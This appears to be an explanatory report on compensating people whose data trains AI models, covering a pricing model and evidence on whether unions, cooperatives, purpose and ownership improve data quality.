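In the version without compensation, photographers who use the website must let it train its AI on their work. Lea will leave unless her sales cover her costs of about $52. If she left, the AI would get worse and be harder to steer towards her customers' tastes. The website keeps photographs cheap, at $3.51, so that just enough people buy hers to cover her costs.

In the other version, the photographers can opt out of training, and the rest share 30% of the revenue from AI images. Lea's half covers her costs many times over. The website no longer needs to protect her sales, so it raises the price of photographs to $6.25, and most customers switch to the AI.

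| | No compensation | Compensation, split equally | Compensation, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photograph | $3.51 | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI image | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Photographs Hugo sells | 349 | 75 | 75 |
| Photographs Lea sells | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| AI images sold | 602 | 925 | 925 |
| Hugo's income before costs | $367 | $904 | $1,112 |
| Lea's income before costs | $52 | $763 | $555 |

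Neither photographer wants to opt out, because one who did so alone would lose the AI income without winning back any customers. Both are better off with compensation. Customers are worse off, because photographs cost more and the website charges them everything an AI image is worth to them. The website also earns less in this example, about $3,890 instead of $4,290, so it would compensate the photographers only if the law required it. If the photographers' costs were higher, it could prefer to pay them voluntarily.

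The AI is equally good in all three columns because Luo and colleagues assume that the quality of each photographer's work is fixed and that both photographers supply data whether or not they get paid for it. Their model is about who sells what, so it can't show whether payment would lead anyone to take more care and supply better data.

The loss of sales depends on three other assumptions. The first is that leaving withdraws the data. If the website had a permanent licence to Lea's old pictures, as many platforms do under their terms, her threat to leave would be weaker, and the website would have less reason to protect her sales even if it didn't compensate her. The second is that customers can get what they want from the AI with little effort. If getting the right image took long enough, the AI would be less attractive and Lea could win back some of her customers. The third is that one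 company sets both prices. A photographer selling through her own website could keep the price at $3.51 while collecting royalties from somebody else's AI.

This example has only two photographers, and the AI needs both. On a site with a million photographers, the company could lose any one of them without noticing, so an individual's threat to leave wouldn't protect her sales. A union might be able to make the threat on everyone's behalf.

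Weighting the payments by how much each photographer's work improves the AI moves about $208 from Lea to Hugo and changes nothing else in the table. The weighting can matter more when one person's data adds little to the AI's quality. If the AI learned only about a tenth as much from each of Lea's pictures as the example assumes, her weighted payment would just cover her costs at the website's new prices. If it learned any less, she would leave the site. With an equal split, she would stay however little her pictures improved the AI.

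The website's operators would still want her to stay, because the AI needs her pictures to serve people who like her style. More generally, a pay formula that rewards the average quality of a model's output can underpay people whose data widens the range of tastes the model can serve, and a right to withhold lets those people leave.

However, weighting gives Lea more reason to improve her pictures. Luo and colleagues leave open how compensation would affect the creation of new work, but their formulas give some indication. If Lea made her pictures 10% better, her income would rise by about $36 under an equal split and by about $62 under a weighted one. Without compensation it would rise by only $5, all of which would go to the higher cost of maintaining better work.

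Those gains are so large partly because Lea is one of only two contributors. With an equal split among a million photographers, each would again be tempted to free-ride, as under a national dividend.

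## Do purpose, membership and a say in decisions improve the data?

A union that could withdraw thousands of photographers' work at once could use that power to set standards as well as raise the price. Advocates of data unions and cooperatives expect this to improve the data, but it isn't obvious how membership or a vote would make people work more carefully.

### What a group could do

A data union mainly affects the terms of work. A freelancer who builds a good reputation with one buyer usually has to start again with the next. Weyl has suggested that a union could certify its members' work and keep reputation scores. If a union did this for radiologists who label chest X-rays for several AI companies, a radiologist who guessed at labels for one company would lose work from the others.

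The union could also refuse bad jobs. If a company allows only 20 seconds per X-ray, it can replace one radiologist who objects. If all the radiologists refuse, it has to allow more time, and the labels should improve even if the doctors care only about money.

A data cooperative holds its members' data, so it can remove duplicates, put dates and units into one format, and look for gaps. If a patients' cooperative had 9,000 members in cities and 40 in mountain villages, it could see that it needed more villagers, which no single patient could see. Mendonça and colleagues describe MIDATA, a Swiss health cooperative whose members choose which doctors and researchers may use their data and govern the cooperative through a general assembly. They don't report how accurate its records are.

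Either kind of group could use peer pressure. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting fisheries and irrigation systems. The groups that run them decide clearly who belongs, let members change the rules, appoint monitors who answer to the members, and match penalties to the offence. In a data pool, one careless batch might bring a warning and some training, and a fifth might bring expulsion. This would give honest beginners a chance to improve, whereas many platforms would close their accounts. But monitoring would be harder than in an irrigation system, where farmers can see a blocked ditch, because members of a data pool can't see whether someone read a comment before labelling it.

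Membership rules can also harm the data. Certified members have a reason to keep others out, because they earn more when there are fewer of them. A translators' union that required a degree might exclude the best speakers of a village dialect.

### Free-riding, low turnout and the cost of checking

Even a small union that splits its earnings equally gives members a reason to free-ride, so it has to check their work. But checking can cost more than the data is worth. Suppose each member sells 100 short recordings at 10 cents apiece, and a checker who earns $15 an hour needs a minute for each. Checking one recording costs 25 cents, more than twice its price. Checking five of the 100 at random costs $1.25, an eighth of the $10 that all 100 sell for. Those five checks have a 97% chance of exposing someone who faked half of the recordings, but only a 23% chance of exposing someone who faked five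 of them. Members could check each other without pay, but they might skimp on that too, or approve their friends' work.

Reputation only influences people who stay with a project. *Aya Dataset* (2024) describes a year-long open project in which volunteers wrote and edited examples for training language models in many languages. Volunteers took part in an average of 1.3 sessions, mostly soon after they joined, and the organisers call this turnover one of two main obstacles to consistent quality.

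Voting rights also matter only if members use them. Some evidence on this comes from decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members vote through software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) treats low participation as an unresolved problem. But low turnout is not inevitable. In *Democracy for DAOs*, Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet (2025) found that participation held steady or rose across more than 3,000 proposals in 14 DAOs on one network, the Internet Computer. Pignolet works for DFINITY, which develops that network.

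Turnout matters for data quality because it affects who sets the standards. If 2% of a pool's 100,000 members vote, a majority of 1,001 can decide what counts as acceptable data, and they may be the heaviest uploaders, who gain most from lenient checks. High turnout wouldn't guarantee strict standards, because a majority might still prefer rules that its own work can pass. Mendonça and colleagues add that large, varied memberships can reach deadlock, and that members with different technical skills submit data in inconsistent forms.

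### Tumour cells or "objects of interest"

A group might also improve data by giving people a shared purpose. Several experiments have tested the effect of purpose while keeping pay the same, though none gave contributors rights over the data.

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. Everyone earned 10 cents for the first image and a cent less for each one after that, down to 2 cents, and could stop after any image. The researchers told one group that they were helping to identify tumour cells, and thanked them. They asked a second group to mark "objects of interest" without explaining why. They gave a third group no explanation either, and told them that their labels would be discarded.

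| | Told the purpose | No explanation | Told the labels would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Finished five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre (average per worker) | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Knowing the purpose led more people to start and keep going, but it improved accuracy much less. When Chandler and Kapelner compared image by image, which is closer to what a buyer receives, the gain was only 0.7 percentage points and could easily have been chance. The gain looks larger in the table, perhaps partly because accuracy dropped by about 14 points once people had done more than ten images, and the people who knew the purpose did more images. The gain was 3.9 points among Americans, on the edge of statistical significance, and there was none among Indian workers.

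People who expected the researchers to discard their labels were 7.2 points less accurate. They also knew that nobody would check their work. This seems a likelier cause than the work feeling pointless, because they afterwards rated the task almost as meaningful as the group given no explanation did (3.44 against 3.54 out of 5). A cooperative that gave its members an inspiring mission but never checked their work might therefore get less accurate labels than it hoped for.

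### Volunteers who did less and did it better

Volunteers on Zooniverse, a website where the public classifies images for scientists, responded differently. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (Lyons and Zhang, 2019) reports an experiment in which 3,300 users were invited to classify photographs of East African grazing land. A random third read that their work would advance crowd science and machine learning, another third read that it would save the researchers time and replace paid student assistants, and the rest read neither message.

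The volunteers who read about the scientific benefit answered every question correctly for 49% of their images, compared with 45% for those who read about saving time and 35% for those who read neither message. The difference between 45% and 35% could have been due to chance. Both messages reduced the number of images that people classified, so the number of accurate classifications stayed about the same.

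That trade-off can still benefit an AI developer. Suppose one volunteer classifies 100 images and gets 35% right, while another classifies 71 and gets 49% right. Each supplies about 35 correct classifications, but the first also supplies 65 wrong ones and the second only 36.

The experiment had only 197 participants, and Lyons and Zhang couldn't tell whether the messages made people more careful or attracted different people. A union's mission statement could do either. Pay may also explain the contrast with Mechanical Turk. Chandler and Kapelner paid their workers for every extra image, so enthusiastic workers had an obvious reason to do more, whereas volunteers gained nothing by hurrying.

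### Who owns the nursing home?

People might take more care over their work if they knew that no shareholder would profit from it. *Does Work Quality Differ between the Public and Private Sectors?* (Andersen, Bruntse and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk. Workers typed up six handwritten staff time sheets for a nursing home. They earned a flat fee, with no deduction for mistakes. The employer was "Bergen County Nursing Home", a public body, for some workers and "Bergen Nursing Home Corporation", a private company, for others.

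In the first experiment, with 612 workers, those working for the private home had 36% higher odds of making at least one typing error, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference came mainly from workers who could later say which kind of home had employed them. Workers also had to correct six wrong totals that the researchers had planted, and did so equally well for both homes.

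People who notice such things may be unusual in other ways, so the second experiment made half of its 405 workers notice by having them type the employer's name and confirm whether it was public or private. Across all 405 workers, the type of home made no significant difference.

| Workers who made at least one typing error | Public home | Private home |
|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | about 66% | about 54% |
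| With the reminder | 44% | 62% |

Andersen and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, where the public home did much better. In the top row, worked out from their published odds ratios, the public home did worse, though that gap could be due to chance. The planted errors again showed no difference.

The effect depended on a reminder and disappeared when workers had to spot wrong totals, the harder part of the job, so it is a weak basis for redesigning data markets. Copying a number correctly takes attention, but spotting a wrong total is closer to what AI companies pay experts to do. The workers also had no ownership in either case, with no vote, no share of any profit and no right to take their work back. The results fit the idea that people care who benefits from their effort, which might favour a cooperative over a company, but Andersen and colleagues didn't test a cooperative.

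### Karya's royalties

Karya, a nonprofit in India, comes closer to ownership. It pays people in poor communities to record speech and do other data work in their own languages. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, plus a 50% bonus for recordings that passed an accuracy check. When Karya resells a dataset, all the revenue goes to the workers who contributed to it.

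Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher who uses Karya's data and sits unpaid on its oversight board, told TIME that the data typically has an error rate below 1%, which she said almost never happens with other data. Her experience is some evidence of quality, but it isn't a controlled comparison, and she attributed the low error rate to Karya's high wages rather than its royalties.

The accuracy bonus could produce the same result without ownership. Chandrika, a teacher whom TIME interviewed, earned about $31 for six hours of recording and was due roughly $16 more once her clips passed. The royalties give people less reason to take care, because Karya divides them in proportion to hours worked. An hour of unclear speech would earn the same share as an hour of clear speech if both got into the dataset. Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each, but none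 of the workers TIME met had received any yet.

Karya also chooses who takes part. Its chief executive, Manu Chopra, said that when Karya opened the app to everyone, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. Karya now recruits through local charities, which give access codes to poorer and more varied groups. If his account is right, this change probably did more to broaden the data's coverage than royalties could have, and Karya's managers made it without a vote of the workers.

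Karya says on its website that it has employed more than 130,000 people and that it paid out 81% of its data revenue as wages in the last fiscal year. Neither figure measures the quality of the data.

### Recordings from a village, a slum and a university

Karya's website lists a study that did measure quality, *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* (Abraham, Goel and colleagues, 2020). The study collected 109 hours of Marathi speech from 36 people: 12 in a remote village, 12 in a city slum, and 12 engineering students in Mumbai. Participants read sentences from a phone for one rupee per sentence, earning about $45 each.

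The researchers used speech recognition software to test whether each recording matched its sentence. The software had been trained on Hindi, a language related to Marathi, so they then trained it on most of the Marathi recordings and tested it again on the rest.

| Recordings that matched their sentence | Before Marathi training | After Marathi training |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 67.6% | 71.2% |
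| Villagers | 63.9% | 81.7% |
| Slum residents | 65.1% | 76.9% |

These figures support the researchers' conclusion that the low-income readers' data was comparable to the students', but they don't show that it was better. The team listened to a sample of the mismatched clips from the first test and found nothing wrong with 24% of them. A good recording can score low if the software was trained on too little speech in that accent, and the villagers' large gain suggests that the training data had included few voices like theirs. If so, their recordings were especially valuable for widening the range of voices in the data.

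Ownership can't explain any of this. All three groups were paid the same, and the team released the recordings to the public for free, so there were no royalties to share. The villagers also had an hour of help from the researchers. They and the slum residents helped one another and spoke of their pride in Marathi, while many of the students called the work boring. Peer support and pride, two of the benefits people hope to get from a cooperative, therefore appeared without one.

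Karya's founders had also tested rural workers on a different job, typing out handwritten words (Chopra, Medhi Thies and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings*). According to Abraham and colleagues, such workers were more accurate than commercial firms at a similar cost. This further supports recruiting them, whether or not they own the data they produce.

### Vana's automatic checks

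Vana is a network on which people pool data they have exported from services such as Reddit and decide together how AI developers may use it. Winn reports in *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models*, an article for MIT's news office, that it had more than a million users and over 20 active pools. More than 140,000 of the users contributed their Reddit data to train one model. Vana's co-founder Anna Kazlauskas told Winn that the system exists "to get better data", meaning data now held by big technology companies. Her claim is about access, and Winn reports no test of the data's accuracy or the contributors' honesty.

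Each pool sets its own automatic checks, known as proof of contribution. Vana's *Proof of Contribution* gives the example of a pool for ChatGPT conversations:

1. A member uploads the file that OpenAI supplied, along with the download link from OpenAI's email.
2. The checking software downloads its own copy and confirms that the two files are identical.
3. It compares the conversations with earlier uploads to find duplicates.
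4. Another language model reads a sample and scores it for qualities such as coherence, relevance and length.

This is a good way to catch a forged file, but it can't catch a real conversation staged for the reward, because OpenAI's copy would contain the same conversation. Rewarding length also gives people a reason to ramble. A pool's founders also have to build the checks properly. In the sample output from Vana's *Create Proof-of-Contribution Job*, a file passes as valid with scores of zero for both authenticity and uniqueness. That is only a template, but a pool would have very little protection if its founder left it unchanged.

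Vana's *What are DataDAOs?* says that members earn tokens for data that passes the DAO's checks, and that they vote on those checks in proportion to their tokens. Since people can trade the tokens, someone could buy votes without contributing any data. People who upload a lot also get more say than people with a few rare and valuable records, unless the scoring favours rarity. Giving each member one vote would avoid both problems, but it would make Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many members, more rewarding.

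Vana also pays rewards to whole pools. According to its *DataDAO Rewards*, half of a pool's score depends on the fees that developers pay to use the data, 30% on trading in the pool's token and 20% on the number of contributors. The fees probably reflect quality to some extent, since developers have little reason to keep paying for bad data. But a pool could raise the rest of its score through speculative trading and by recruiting more contributors, without improving its data.

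### Speech given away and speech held in trust

Volunteers can check each other's work even when they don't own the data. Common Voice, a project started by Mozilla, asks some people to read sentences aloud and others to check the recordings. A recording passes if two listeners approve it before two reject it. If each listener wrongly approves 10% of bad recordings, and listeners judge independently, about 3% of bad recordings pass.

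Contributors to Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of voice recordings, waive their rights, so any company can use the recordings for anything without paying. In 2020 Rosana Ardila and colleagues used them to train speech recognition systems in 12 languages. The recordings are clearly useful, but the researchers didn't compare them with recordings from people who were paid or who kept their rights.

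Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, instead holds recordings of the Māori language as a guardian for the community, under a licence meant to ensure that any use benefits Māori people. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech for it in ten days, and its first speech recognition system reached 86% accuracy, as Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022.

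Trust in the guardian may well have contributed to that remarkable response, but many of the speakers also wanted to keep their language alive, and Te Hiku ran the collection as a contest between groups. The 86% measures the performance of the finished system, which depends on the software and the amount of speech as well as on how carefully people read. To find out what guardianship added, someone would have to record similar Māori speakers for an ordinary company, and many of them might refuse. If they did, the main benefit of community control would be making it possible to collect the data.

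### How to test ownership by itself

None of these experiments or schemes varied ownership while keeping everything else the same, and there seems to be no published study that has. An organisation like Karya could run one. It would recruit people before explaining the terms, then give everyone the same wage, training, sentences and accuracy checks. A lottery would decide which of four offers each person got:

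- a fixed payment of $29, the average royalty in 2023;
- royalties with an expected value of $29;
- the fixed payment and a right to withdraw the recordings later; or
- the fixed payment and a vote on who may buy the recordings.

Listeners who didn't know each contributor's terms would count the errors before anyone could withdraw. Comparing each other group with the fixed-payment group would then show how royalties, withdrawal and voting each affect the care people take. The researchers would also need to track who withdrew, to see how the dataset's coverage changed. The lottery would have to assign terms to whole villages rather than individuals, because neighbours who record together would soon compare their terms.
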